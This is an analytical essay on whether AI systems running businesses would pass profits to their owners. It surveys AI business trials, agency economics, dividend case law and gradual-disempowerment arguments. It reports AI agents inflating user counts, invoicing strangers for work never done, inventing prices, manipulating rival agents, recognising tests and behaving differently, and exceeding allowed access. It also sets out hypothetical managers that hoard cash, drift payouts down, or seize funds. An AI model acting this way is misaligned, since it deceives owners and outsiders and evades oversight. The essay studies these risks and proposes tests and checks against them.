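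Training seems to explain some of the difference. Novak (2026) reports in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* that an earlier Claude model earned less after Anthropic removed training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Andon Labs thinks the same training had contributed to dishonest dealing. So an owner who trusts one version of an AI manager can't assume that the next will behave the same way.

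### The cost of running the agents

The seven models in Bottleneck Labs' trial spent about $360 on their businesses and $2,800 on computing, or $400 of computing per agent, which is more than the $300 each had to invest. The computing bill did not come out of the agents' accounts, so they had no financial reason to keep it down. Andon Labs' 15 businesses lost $2,742 between them. Their full cost was higher, because that figure excludes the computing bill, which Andon Labs has not published.

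Almost all of Bottleneck Labs' agents chose to sleep for most of the trial, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. An agent that wanted computing power for its own sake would presumably have used as much as it could, so this is some evidence against the idea that computing power is to an AI manager what pay is to a human one. The sleeping would still be a problem for an owner who needed the work done.

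In the simulated vending business, a year costs $810 in computing with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra ended with $1,087 more than Sol on average and cost $706 more to run, so if the sales had been real, the owner would have been $381 better off with Astra. That difference could easily be chance, because Astra's average is uncertain by about $1,000.

Computing costs matter less when a business is larger. Princeton University's CEO-Bench simulates 500 days at a start-up with $1 million in cash. The agent acts once a week and must use sales, complaints and cancellations to work out what customers want. Most models finished with less than $1 million, according to 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the best run, Claude Fable 5 finished with $47.1 million, and the computing cost $386.

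### Did any owner get paid?

None of these trials reported a payout to an owner, and some would have penalised one. Under Vending-Bench 2's instructions, the agent is "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year, so an agent that sent its owner $100 in June would finish with a lower score. The table shows what each instruction or measure of success implies for a $100 payment, assuming the agent could make one.

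| Trial | What counted as success | Effect of paying the owner $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Final bank balance | Lowers the score by $100 |
| CEO-Bench | Final cash | Lowers the result by $100 |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Profit | No direct effect, but less to spend on sales |
| Bottleneck Labs' app | Growth | No direct effect, but less to spend on users |
| Steve-001 | Revenue, in the published results | No direct effect, but less to spend on customers |
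| Project Vend, second phase | Sales and revenue targets, and avoiding losses | No direct effect, but less to spend on stock |

So an agent that kept all its cash in Vending-Bench 2 was following its instructions. A real firm that gave its AI manager the same target would have to cancel or change that target before expecting a dividend.

The worst behaviour in these trials mostly harmed outsiders: suppliers, customers, rivals and the people who received Qwen's invoices. The agents also harmed owners, but usually through generosity or poor judgment. The case closest to deceiving an owner is the app whose agent bought users. Bottleneck Labs would have thought the business was growing if it had looked only at the number of users. In the seven-model trial, Grok paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs left out of the revenue figure. The payment may have been a test of Grok's own checkout, and the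 money apparently stayed in the business apart from any fees.

An agent in one of Andon Labs' simulated contests also chose not to tell its managers about a dispute. The Ukrainian report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks and then charged $2.14 itself. Claude Opus 5 complained to Sol but said it would not report the matter to the managers, because Sol had competed rather than committed fraud. When Opus cut its own price to match, Sol asked the managers to punish Opus. They sent the same non-committal reply to every message and never intervened.

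The absence of theft in these trials is only weak evidence that AI managers would pay owners their returns. Few of the businesses had a surplus, and no published account describes an owner asking for one, so the agents had little occasion to refuse a payment or invent a reason for delaying it. Opus 5.5 did invent prices when that helped it buy cheaply. An agent with a growth target might treat an owner's request for cash as another negotiation, but these trials did not test this.

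Misconduct towards outsiders can also cost the owner money later. If Bottleneck Labs had not cancelled Qwen's invoices, anyone who paid one could have demanded the money back, and the agent has no money of its own to repay them.

### How to test it directly

A direct test would give an AI manager more cash than it could use well and an owner who wanted to be paid. Suppose a simulated firm has £10 million and needs to keep £1 million in reserve. It can put £2 million into a project that will earn 12% a year, and its other projects will earn between 2% and 6%. The owner could earn 8% elsewhere at the same risk, so the right payout is £7 million. The manager would have to estimate the returns from sales figures and proposals, but the researchers would know the true returns, so they could measure how much of any shortfall in the payout went to poor projects, idle cash or unnecessary computing.

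The owner would ask the manager how much money the firm could spare and then ask for it. The researchers would vary the manager's instructions and how closely the owner checks. The manager would be told to grow the firm, make a profit, maximise the firm's value in ten years, or maximise payouts, discounted at 8% a year. A trusting owner would accept any answer, a more careful one would ask for the figures behind it, and the strictest would hire an accountant to review every project and tell the manager so in advance.

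Four instructions and three levels of checking make 12 combinations. Running each combination 20 times would take 240 runs, and computing would cost about $93,000 if each run cost as much as the best run of CEO-Bench. Different causes of withholding should produce different patterns in the results.

| Why the manager keeps the money | What the researchers would probably see |
|---|---|
| It is obeying the instruction | Large shortfalls when told to grow, small ones when told to maximise payouts |
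| It overrates its projects | Money in poor projects even when told to maximise payouts, with the same forecasts in its notes and its letters |
| It has learned to be cautious | Idle cash under every instruction |
| It is withholding deliberately | Smaller shortfalls under close checking, and letters that contradict its notes |

Close checking might also help an honest manager, because explaining a forecast can expose a mistake in it. To tell lies from honest mistakes, the researchers would need to compare the manager's letters with its notes and reasoning, and they could use Andon Labs' strict definition of a lie.

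They would also need a version in which the firm had good uses for all £10 million. The right payout would then be nothing, and a manager that paid whatever the owner asked for would fail. Another version, in which the owner never mentioned payment, would test whether the manager offered any.

The hardest problem may be that the manager recognises the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected it was being tested in Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the published paper about the test. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trick and customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it came 12th. A manager that suspected a test of its loyalty might pay its owners promptly during the test and behave differently in a real firm.

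Researchers could make the test harder to spot by placing the owner's request among hundreds of routine decisions. They could also try it on a real business that an AI system already runs at a profit. Steve-001 has more than doubled the revenue of the business it runs. If that business is profitable, Skyfall could ask Steve how much cash the business can spare and compare the answer with an accountant's independent estimate.

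## Would competition and the power to replace managers keep losses small?

An owner who suspects an AI manager of hoarding can replace it, and if several companies sell AI managers, each has a reason to offer a better deal than its rivals. Human agents face similar pressures, and in rich countries they mostly pass returns on to the owners, even though they have households to support. The economist Robin Hanson sees no good reason to expect AI agents to do much worse.

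### Do cleverer agents cost more?

Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) replied to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described how people might gradually lose control of the future to AI systems. Hanson took Christiano to fear that delegating to ever more capable agents would eventually leave people worse off than before. Hanson thought it more plausible that losses would grow in proportion to the value the agents created. If owners lose £5 million when their agents create £100 million, they might lose £10 million when their agents create £200 million, but they would then keep £190 million instead of £95 million.

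Economists typically model agents as reasoning perfectly in every situation, and still find only modest agency rents. According to Hanson, agency problems get worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results depend more on luck, and when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another. He does not list cleverness among these factors. He suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to run the kingdom would do better with a more capable agent. Anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different should therefore have to show why.

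The monarch's agent would also face courts and rival ministers who understand government about as well as the agent does. Owners of a firm run by AI may have nobody like that to rely on. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, by Carlier and Davidson, describes a shortage of models in which the owner is less capable than the agent. That shortage therefore weakens Hanson's argument. The usual models even assume that the owner knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that one can easily write a model in which an owner rewards a result without realising that the agent can achieve it by doing harm. He suspected that economists pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so obvious. An owner would be in this position if they rewarded a manager for raising the firm's value without realising that cancelling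 the dividend would raise it.

The models also assume that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson expect this to be true as long as people use AI agents at all, because people would soon stop using agents they couldn't hold to an agreement. One reader objected that people might accept small losses if AI agents were useful enough. For example, a human manager might earn the owners £8 million a year and pay out all of it, while an AI manager earns £12 million and pays out £9 million. The owners lose £3 million a year but will keep the AI manager, because the human would pay them only £8 million. Being able to replace a manager only keeps owners from getting less than the next best manager would pay them.

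Carlier and Davidson add that these models' results depend heavily on their assumptions. Hanson replied that people make this complaint about every economic theory, and that he had claimed only that the other side bore the burden of proof. His reply is a fair defence of using the models at all, but the modest rents in them are weak evidence about agents that know far more than their owners, since hardly any of the models include such an agent.

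Economists and computer scientists have since begun to write models for AI agents, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) surveys several of them. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), an agent receives a fixed share of the value it produces and chooses which language model to use and how much computing to spend. In the earlier example of a manager that makes purchasing decisions, the first £10 of computing improves a decision by £100 and the second £10 improves it by £15. If the company that operates the manager pays for the computing and receives a share of the improvement, a 10% share just covers the first £10, and the owners keep £90. The second £10 would be worthwhile for the company only if the owners offered a two-thirds share, which would leave them £38 of the £115. They do better with the 10% share, even though each decision is then slightly worse than it should be. The total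 loss is £5 a decision, which is the kind of modest loss Hanson expects, but the owners need to know all these figures to set the share.

The share also has to go to someone who wants money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that incentive pay, the standard remedy for human managers, "has no purchase" on an artificial agent. Such a contract would therefore have to influence the company behind the AI manager.

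### Bidding against copies

Training a new human manager takes years, but anyone with the software can copy an AI manager in minutes. Carlier and Davidson accept that this could reduce agency rents. An owner could auction the job among otherwise identical agents and choose the one that would take the least. When a reader suggested that competition should remove the rents entirely, Carlier and Davidson replied that this would require nearly perfect competition.

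An auction is good at lowering fees. Suppose a developer charges £500,000 a year for an AI manager that costs £60,000 to run. Rivals with equally good systems could push the fee down towards £60,000, saving the owners up to £440,000 a year. But suppose every one of these systems would also put £2 million a year into projects that earn 4% when the cost of capital is 8%. That would cost the owners £1 million a year, and no bidder could offer to give up that £1 million, because no bidder receives it.

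A developer whose system invested better could advertise the fact, but owners might need years of results to check the claim. Replacing one copy of a model with another would not help, because the new copy would have the same habits. Systems from different developers are closer to being real rivals than copies of one model are, although they may share some habits because they have learned from much of the same human writing.

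Copies may not compete on fees either. If one bidder asks for £500,000, another can normally win the job by asking for £490,000. But a bidder that knows its rival reasons exactly as it does can expect the rival to make the same bid, so both do better by asking for £500,000 than £490,000. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested this reasoning by telling language models how similar they were to the other player in games where each could gain by not cooperating. High similarity could lead the models to cooperate, but their responses differed greatly.

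Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that language models tended to cooperate even in games where each player could have gained by acting differently. They caution that their results depend on the prompts and the models, and that some studies of AI agents in markets find higher prices than competition should produce, while others find behaviour that looks almost random.

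Instructions greatly affect how much AI agents cooperate. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compared strategies that four language models wrote with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Pairs of neutral strategies from the same model cooperated 88% to 100% of the time, while pairs of aggressive ones did so 0% to 41% of the time. An owner holding an auction would therefore want bidders with aggressive instructions, but the developers would write those instructions and would earn more from gentler ones.

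### The least a manager can pay

Lambrecht and Myers (2007), in *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment*, work out how much owners would receive from managers who took as much as they could. The owners can force the managers out, but thousands of shareholders have to organise to do it, which uses up part of the firm's value. The managers therefore pay the owners just enough that they would gain nothing by forcing the managers out.

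Suppose a firm is worth £100 million, earns £10 million a year, and has owners who require a 10% return. If taking control would destroy 20% of the firm's value, the owners would be left with £80 million, which would earn £8 million a year. Managers who pay out £8 million a year give the owners no reason to take control, and can keep the other £2 million. If taking control would destroy 60% of the value, the managers need to pay out only £4 million a year.

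Lambrecht and Myers give the example of a firm in a declining industry, which the owners would eventually want to close to use its capital elsewhere. The capital is worth 100, the interest rate is 5%, and owners who revolt recover 70% of the value. In bad times the managers must therefore pay a fixed dividend of 3.5 a year (5% of 70). Since they pay a return on only 70% of the capital, they keep the business open too long, until demand is about 25% below the level at which closing would be best. Near the end they even pay the dividend with their own money, hoping for a recovery. An AI manager has no money of its own, so it would have to close the firm or find the money somewhere else.

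In *A Lintner Model of Payout and Managerial Rents* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2010), payouts and managers' rents rise and fall together. If owners would recover 80% of the value by revolting, a manager who wants to take another £1 must also pay shareholders another £4. Managers in this model pay out cash "because they want to take out rents", so a manager that wants no rents would not have that reason to pay.

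Suppose an AI manager takes nothing and reinvests the whole £10 million at 10%. A year later the firm is worth £110 million, and owners who took control would get £88 million instead of £80 million. That increase is the 10% return they require, so they still have no reason to revolt, even though they have received no cash. If the reinvested money earned only 4% a year, reinvesting £10 million would add £4 million to the firm's value, and the manager would have to pay out about £7.1 million to prevent a revolt. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

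| Value lost if owners take control | Least payout if the manager takes the rest | Least payout if it reinvests the rest at 10% | Least payout if it reinvests the rest at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £8.0m | Nothing | £7.1m |
| 60% | £4.0m | Nothing | £2.9m |

The last column assumes that the owners know the projects will earn 4%. If the manager sincerely forecasts 10% and the owners believe it, they will accept no payout. An overconfident manager with no wants may therefore never have to pay the owners anything, even though a selfish manager in this model has to share each year's takings with them.

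In either case, much depends on how difficult and expensive it is to replace a manager. An AI manager needs no severance pay and has no old friends on the board, so it should be cheap and easy to remove. However, Lambrecht and Myers point out that owners who force managers out may lose the managers' specialised knowledge. An AI manager that has made every decision for five years may hold most of what anyone knows about the firm. Owners lose less if they have a right to its records and can give them to a successor. A copy of the same model with the same records would preserve all the knowledge, but it would also keep making the same investments.

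The threat of dismissal deters human managers because they would lose their rents. An AI manager with no personal wants has no rents to lose, so the threat may not change its behaviour unless it expects a successor to pursue a different goal. Replacing it with a better system would still limit the owners' losses.

### When takeovers become harder

A raider who buys a whole company does not have to organise thousands of shareholders, so a takeover can be an easier way to remove managers than a shareholder revolt. American antitakeover laws of the 1980s and 1990s weakened that threat, and some researchers have used them to study how payouts change as a result. Francis, Hasan and colleagues (2011), in *Corporate Governance and Dividend Payout Policy*, found that protected firms became less likely to pay dividends and paid out a smaller share of their profits. The effect was larger in small firms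 and in those with poor governance.

In *Playing it Safe?*, Gormley and Matsa (2014) found that protected firms also held more cash, and that their acquisitions of businesses in other fields rose by more than a quarter compared with unaffected firms in the same state and industry. The managers tended to buy businesses that produced steady cash, and their own firms' share prices fell when they announced the deals. Gormley and Matsa conclude that managers were reducing the risk of failure at the shareholders' expense. An AI manager told above all to keep a firm alive could make similar purchases.

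Baker's finding that these laws changed little is a reason to doubt both results. A further complication is that, across 34 countries, dividends fell after new laws made takeovers easier. The fall was larger in firms that could use the cash to grow, so owners who can count on a takeover if things go wrong may be more willing to leave money in the firm.

A laboratory experiment avoids the problem of working out what a law did. In Oprea (2008), *Free Cash Flow and Takeover Threats*, people playing managers took more for themselves in firms with a lot of cash, and the threat of a takeover reduced this. In firms with little cash, the threat did not reduce self-dealing, and it led managers to pay out money too early to look generous. The threat therefore reduced self-dealing where Jensen's theory says owners have the most to lose, but these managers were people who had something to gain by taking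 the money.

### Firms that keep their profits outgrow the others

Competition for customers discourages some kinds of waste, which is presumably why Giroud and Mueller found higher wages and overheads after the antitakeover laws only where competition was weak. But not paying dividends doesn't raise a firm's costs, and it leaves the firm more money to expand.

Suppose two firms start with £100 million each and earn 10% a year. One pays out half its profit and the other pays out nothing. After thirty years the first has £432 million and the second has £1,745 million, which is 80% of their joint capital. If the second firm earned only 7% a year, it would by then have cost its owners more than half of what they had, as the earlier example of reinvestment showed, but it would still be the larger firm, with £761 million, or 64% of the total.

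The first firm's owners lose nothing from its slower growth. If they invest their dividends in other firms that earn 10%, their wealth grows as fast as the second firm does. Their own firm grows more slowly only because it pays them dividends, which is why they own it. But if some firms pay dividends and others keep their profits, the firms that keep them will gradually come to make up most of the economy, unless owners reinvest in firms that pay.

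Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reach an even stronger conclusion about firms that face uncertain earnings and fail if they run out of money. A firm that maximises the present value of its payouts keeps a limited reserve and pays out everything above it. A run of losses is certain to exhaust that reserve eventually, and the firm then fails. A firm that holds back more than its owners would like has a chance of surviving forever. After a long enough time, practically all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximise the present value of their payouts.

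"Long enough" may be very long. In the earlier cash reserve example, the owners wanted to keep no more than £4 million, which left a 0.5% chance of failure each year. At that rate, half of such firms would fail within about 139 years, while about 99% of firms that kept £10 million would still be in business after that time.

Easy copying could protect owners. Dutta and Radner found that competition reliably selects firms that maximise payouts in only one case, when anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Investors would then never fund a firm that held back money, because they could fund a copy that paid out in full. But this requires copying the whole firm, including its customers, sites and licences, and the AI manager is only one part of it. A business that sells an app is much closer to this case than an airport is.

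Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, find that competition does favour firms that maximise profit. They define profit as what a firm earns from its capital, whereas Dutta and Radner define it as what the firm pays its investors. In Blume and Easley's model, each owner runs one firm, which grows only from its own earnings. The firm's survival depends on its return multiplied by the owner's discount factor, which is the weight the owner gives to next year compared with this year. A firm that turns £1 into £1.10 and whose owner has a discount factor of 0.95 scores 1.045. A firm that turns £1 into £1.08 but has a more patient owner, with a factor of 0.98, scores 1.058 and will eventually drive the first out of the market.

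When owners are equally patient, the firm that invests better wins, so competition should remove managers that waste enough money. Competition also favours patience, and an AI manager told to plan for the next hundred years may be far more patient than the firm's owners.

### Who would check the manager?

Most owners rely on a board to decide whether to keep a manager. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) models how AI advice to a human chief executive could affect that decision. A chief executive who can't assess a deal may ask the board for help, but asking suggests a lack of ability and makes dismissal more likely. An AI adviser offers help privately and at almost no cost, so the chief executive consults the board less. Because the board would otherwise hear too little from the firm, the controlling shareholders choose a friendlier one, which may keep the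 chief executive even when someone better is available.

When AI advice to the chief executive makes the board friendlier, chief executives lose their jobs less often, and shareholders can pay them less because the job is safer. If the AI mainly solves problems in the chief executive's place, the firm is worth less and the chief executive is no better off. If it mainly improves the chief executive's own skills, the firm is worth more, but the board still becomes friendlier. Giving the directors AI advice as well reverses the effect only if it helps them considerably more than it helps the chief executive.

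This is a theory, and Ferreira and Li assume that the chief executive must be human and wants to keep the job. An AI manager that did not mind dismissal would have no reason to hide its difficulties, so its board could safely be strict. The directors would still depend on the manager for most of what they knew about the firm.

Owners could use another AI system to check the manager's work, preferably one from a different developer. In experiments in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, language models that read another model's reasoning consistently judged it very similar to their own. An auditor that finds the manager's reasoning familiar may also find it convincing.

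The form of ownership affects how easily owners can act on what the auditor finds. People who live on a cash allowance from the state can vote only for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms within their own country. Trammell and Ho point out that a state investment fund has more power, because it can vote as a shareholder wherever the firm does business. Citizens who hold shares individually each get a vote, but a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give them more control in some respects. In Lambrecht and Myers's terms, if scattered shareholders would destroy 60% of a firm's value by taking control and a single large fund would destroy only 20%, the fund could raise the minimum a selfish manager would pay out from £4 million to £8 million. But someone would have to check the fund's own managers too.

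Citizens could also receive cash and buy whatever shares they liked. Trammell and Ho expect shares with votes to cost slightly more than shares without them. A small investor whose vote will never decide anything has little reason to pay extra for voting shares. But if every small investor buys the cheaper shares, nobody is left to vote against a manager that stops paying shareholders.

The switches Trammell and Ho imagine, which could shut down or destroy machines, may give owners little power. An owner who destroys a £1 million machine loses £1 million, so a manager that expects its owners to act sensibly may ignore the threat. Trammell and Ho also mention a device that lets the owner direct the machine. An owner could use it to put the machine to work for a different firm, where it would still earn something.

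## Would capture look like theft or like a slow fall in payouts?

If an AI manager sent £5 million of a firm's money to a stranger's bank account, the owners would lose £5 million on a known date. But they might lose far more, and never be able to say when, if it kept a slightly larger part of the profit each year and had a sensible reason every time. Drift is this slower kind of capture, in which many small, defensible decisions lower payouts over time. The power to replace a manager protects owners against drift only if they notice it.

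### What an owner would see

Theft can also be slow. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by ACFE, an international association of fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases of people cheating the organisations they worked for. The median loss was $104,000, and the median time to detection was 12 months. For frauds by owners and executives, the medians were $475,000 and 23 months. One fraud in twenty went on for more than five years.

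Thieves tend to leave traces, because they have something to hide and money to spend. In 89% of the cases they had tried to conceal the fraud, most often by forging documents, and about two in five were living beyond their means. An AI manager that lets payouts drift has no need to forge anything and no personal spending to give it away. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and 55% of those tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds. A firm that runs mostly on software has fewer employees to notice and report a problem.

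ACFE counts only schemes for "personal enrichment", which would exclude an AI manager that moved money without enriching anybody. But some of the methods don't require wanting money. The AI agent that invoiced strangers for work it had never done had no use for their payments. Among people who falsified their organisation's accounts, 16% had been under excessive internal pressure to perform, compared with 5% of all fraudsters. An AI manager with a demanding target could be under similar pressure.

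| | Theft | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | False or missing entries | Accurate, with growing retained earnings |
| Stated reasons | False, such as an invented supplier | Plausible and perhaps sincere, such as a new warehouse |
| Speed | One day to several years | Decades |
| Who gains | The thief, or someone the thief favours | Perhaps nobody; perhaps staff, suppliers or the AI's developer |
| How owners find out | A tip, an audit or a missing sum | By working out what a different policy would have paid |
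| Would a court find a wrong? | Usually, given proof | Rarely |

Proof of theft doesn't guarantee repayment. In ACFE's survey, 56% of the organisations recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything. Owners who catch a slow fall in payouts early may do better, because the firm still holds whatever the manager has not yet spent.

### Why courts would rarely find a wrong

In 1975 American Express owned shares in another company that had cost $29.9 million and were worth about $4 million. Two American Express shareholders wanted it to sell them, which they said would save about $8 million in tax. The directors instead gave the shares to shareholders as a special dividend, because they feared that a sale would cut reported profit by $25 million and so hurt American Express's share price. In *Kamin v. American Express Company*, the New York judge, Greenfield (1976), dismissed the shareholders'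 claim without a trial. He ruled that dividends were a matter for the directors. A court would not interfere because of a mistake, even one that cost $8 million, but only in a clear case of fraud, oppression, arbitrary action or breach of trust.

Motive matters more to the courts. Arnold Zidell owned three-eighths of the shares in most of his family's companies, which had paid no dividends while all the main shareholders drew salaries. In 1973 he asked for a rise from $30,000 to $50,000, resigned when the board refused, and then demanded dividends. The companies declared small ones and raised the pay of those who had stayed. A trial court ordered larger dividends, but the Oregon Supreme Court reversed the order in *Zidell v. Zidell, Inc* (Howell, 1977).

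The directors had said that they might have to move a plant, a dock was nearly obsolete, banks could call in their loans, and recent profits were unusually high. Howell found these reasons believable. Zidell had to prove bad faith, and the essential test, taken from an earlier case, was whether the directors' personal interests had dictated the policy. An AI manager with no personal interests would pass that test almost automatically. It would probably also show none of the warning signs the court listed, which include high salaries for those in control, hostility towards minority shareholders and a wish to buy their shares cheaply. It could also produce any number of plausible business reasons.

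American judges sometimes order a payout. A Michigan court made Ford Motor Company pay a very large dividend in 1919, after Henry Ford spoke openly of using its profits to benefit workers and car buyers. An AI manager that admitted it was pursuing size for its own sake might lose a case for the same reason.

English law gives shareholders in private companies another route: they can claim that the company has treated them unfairly. Failing to consider or recommend a reasonable dividend can count as unfair treatment, according to the accountants' body ICAEW (2020), but this is hard to prove. Erskine Chambers' *Failure to pay dividends held to be unfairly prejudicial* describes a claim that succeeded in 2019, involving a company that had paid substantial dividends on one of its two classes of shares for many years. If a manager withheld money from all shareholders equally, a judge would have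 no such contrast to consider.

An AI manager's records might help its owners in court, though. The Zidell directors could not point to any written analysis behind their dividends, and Howell accepted their word because they worked in the business every day. An AI manager usually leaves notes, and often a record of its reasoning. If these showed that it kept cash to stop the owners from interfering with its plans, a court might call that bad faith even though the manager gained nothing personally.

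### Payouts that rise for 38 years

Suppose a firm worth £100 million earns 10% a year and pays out half its profit. The manager then lowers the payout ratio by one percentage point every year, and the retained profit also earns 10%. The last column shows what the owners would have received if the ratio had stayed at 50%.

| Year | Payout ratio | Value of the firm | Payout | Payout at a steady 50% |
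|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | £100m | £5.0m | £5.0m |
| 10 | 40% | £170m | £6.8m | £8.1m |
| 25 | 25% | £450m | £11.2m | £16.9m |
| 38 | 12% | £1,238m | £14.9m | £31.9m |
| 45 | 5% | £2,277m | £11.4m | £44.9m |
| 50 | 0% | £3,617m | Nothing | £57.3m |

The payout depends on both the ratio and the size of the firm. In the first year the ratio falls from 50% to 49%, which takes a fiftieth off the payout, but the firm has grown by 5%, so the owners get 2.9% more than before. As the ratio gets smaller, each one-point fall takes a larger share off the payout. Going from 12% to 11% takes off a twelfth, and growth of 8.8% no longer quite makes up for it. The payout therefore peaks in year 38 and reaches zero twelve years later.

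Until the peak, every annual report would show a record profit and a record dividend. Shareholders tend to compare this year's dividend with last year's, because nobody publishes the dividend that a different policy would have produced. Adjusting for inflation of 2% a year would bring the peak forward only to year 33. Even if the manager invested poorly, and all the retained money earned 7% instead of 10%, payouts would still rise for 32 years.

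The gap between the last two columns overstates the owners' loss. In year 25 their payout is £5.7 million lower than it would have been, but their firm is worth £450 million instead of £339 million. If the cost of capital is also 10% and they can eventually take that money out, they have lost nothing. But if the ratio reaches zero and stays there, all the payouts they ever receive are worth about £69 million today. The other £31 million of their original £100 million is the present value of a £3.6 billion firm that will never pay them anything.

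Nobody could tell from the first 25 years alone whether this was capture, because a founder's family saving for its grandchildren might choose the same payouts.

### How small losses could add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose most of their influence over the economy without any AI system plotting against them. The economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60% of the country's income for over a century. If AI systems did the work instead, businesses would depend much less on people. Firms that insisted on close human supervision would also tend to lose to firms that let AI systems decide faster. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this gradual loss of influence could happen even while each AI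 system successfully followed its instructions, as when an AI manager grows the firm because its owners told it to.

Their argument is about whole societies, and its steps are plausible, but it doesn't measure how large the effect would be. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people start out owning all the world's capital, which earns 10% a year, and AI systems gain control of 1% of each year's profit. If the AI systems reinvest everything they have and people spend half of what they receive, the AI systems would control as much capital as people after about 84 years.

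Most of the fall in people's share comes from spending their income, which is what they own capital for. If they reinvested everything, a leak of 1% of profits would take more than 750 years to halve their share. A larger leak would shrink it faster, and small leaks are hard to stop, because someone with a tiny stake in each of 500 companies can't investigate where 1% of each company's profit went.

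### Richer owners with a smaller share

In the same example, people's capital would have grown more than fiftyfold over those 84 years, so many owners would see little to complain about even if their share of the total halved. Similarly, many landed families stayed rich during the Industrial Revolution, but new fortunes from factories and railways outgrew theirs without anyone stealing their land.

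*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a "dual" economy in which very capable AI systems respect people's property and accumulate capital alongside them. The AI economy grows so much faster that the human economy's share of the total gradually vanishes. Inequality among people might fall again after an initial rise. However small the human share became, its decline would not be capture if the AI systems had built up their capital without diverting anything from human owners.

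Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay wealthy, a case they call relative disempowerment. They still count it as a serious loss, because people would no longer decide what most of the economy was for, and rapid growth could hide the change. They describe a worse outcome in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. An owner whose income had tripled would be poorer in practice if rent and heating had taken up most of her budget and then became five times as expensive.

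For the owner of a single firm, a falling share of the world's wealth is poor evidence of capture. A better test is whether she gets the full return on what she owns and could still insist on getting it. Owners who have grown much richer may be slow to check, since they have little reason to feel cheated.

### Taking the money and running

Christiano, whose scenario Hanson disputed, describes a slow decline that could end abruptly. In the passage Hanson quotes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Christiano suggests that many different goals could lead an AI system to seek influence, and that such a system would aggressively game whatever standard people used to judge it. Unless competition or deliberate effort held such systems back, they could come to dominate large organisations. People might then lose control quite suddenly. For example, "an automated corporation may just take the money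 and run".

An AI manager that stole its firm's money would have no obvious place to take it. Software can't currently own a bank account or a factory, so the money would have to go to a person or to a company that a person had registered. Banks could freeze the accounts, and customers and suppliers might stop dealing with the firm.

A manager that already benefits from drift would have little reason to risk theft. In year 25 of the example, it controls the whole £450 million firm and decides how to use £34 million of the £45 million annual profit. Stealing the money could give it control of the other £11 million a year, but it might lose what it already controls. Drift could still turn into theft if the owners try to stop it. Once they notice and vote to wind up the firm, the manager stands to lose the whole £450 million anyway, so even a risky attempt to move the money could help it reach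 its goal.

This assumes a manager that cares enough about its goal to break the law for it. A manager that was merely cautious or overconfident would presumably argue against the vote and then pay. AI agents sometimes go far beyond what they are allowed to do, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. That attack also bears on Christiano's further worry that people might eventually be unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. A court can deal with one runaway company, but it would have much more trouble with thousands whose managers were copies of the same model and reacted the same way to the same news.

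### Telling drift from sound investment

Owners can start by comparing the profit a firm has retained with the growth in its annual profit. If it retained £40 million over five years and its annual profit rose from £10 million to £12 million, the retained money is earning about 5%. At a cost of capital of 10%, profit should have risen by £4 million. The comparison is crude, because new projects take time to become profitable and the old business may have improved or declined for unrelated reasons. These become less convincing explanations for a low return over ten or fifteen years.

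Owners can also compare the manager's forecasts with the results. Suppose it approved 20 projects, forecast an average return of 12%, and got 9%. Some shortfall is normal even if the forecasts are honest, because a manager that picks the most promising projects will tend to pick those it has overestimated. A capable manager would learn to allow for this once somebody pointed it out. If the shortfall stays the same size year after year and always favours keeping the money over paying it out, something else is wrong. To make this comparison, owners need written forecasts before the money is spent, which are easier to get from an AI manager than from most chief executives.

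Owners should also check a manager's stated reasons for holding back money against what happens later. If a manager holds back £3 million to repair a dock, it should have either a repaired dock or the £3 million a few years later. It is a bad sign if a reserve stays the same size while its stated purpose changes.

But the manager in the 50-year example would pass all these checks. The money it retained earned exactly the cost of capital, its forecasts could have been perfect, and it might have built every warehouse it proposed. Owners could find out whether it was investing on their behalf only by asking for the money. If it was, it would pay, perhaps after warning them what they would be giving up. If it refused, or found a new reason for delay each time, they could no longer rely on being paid.

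The owners have to request enough money to matter, since a manager that wanted to avoid trouble could easily afford an occasional £1 million. Under the usual British rules, they can't vote themselves a larger dividend than the directors recommend, so they would also need to add a right to demand payment to the company's own rules, preferably before appointing the manager. They could also set a standard payout ratio of 50% and require their consent for anything lower. In the first year of the example, the manager would then have to ask to keep an extra £105,000, and the owners would probably agree without much thought. By year 25 it would have to ask to keep an extra £11.2 million, half of what the standard ratio required on that year's profit, which would be much harder to overlook.

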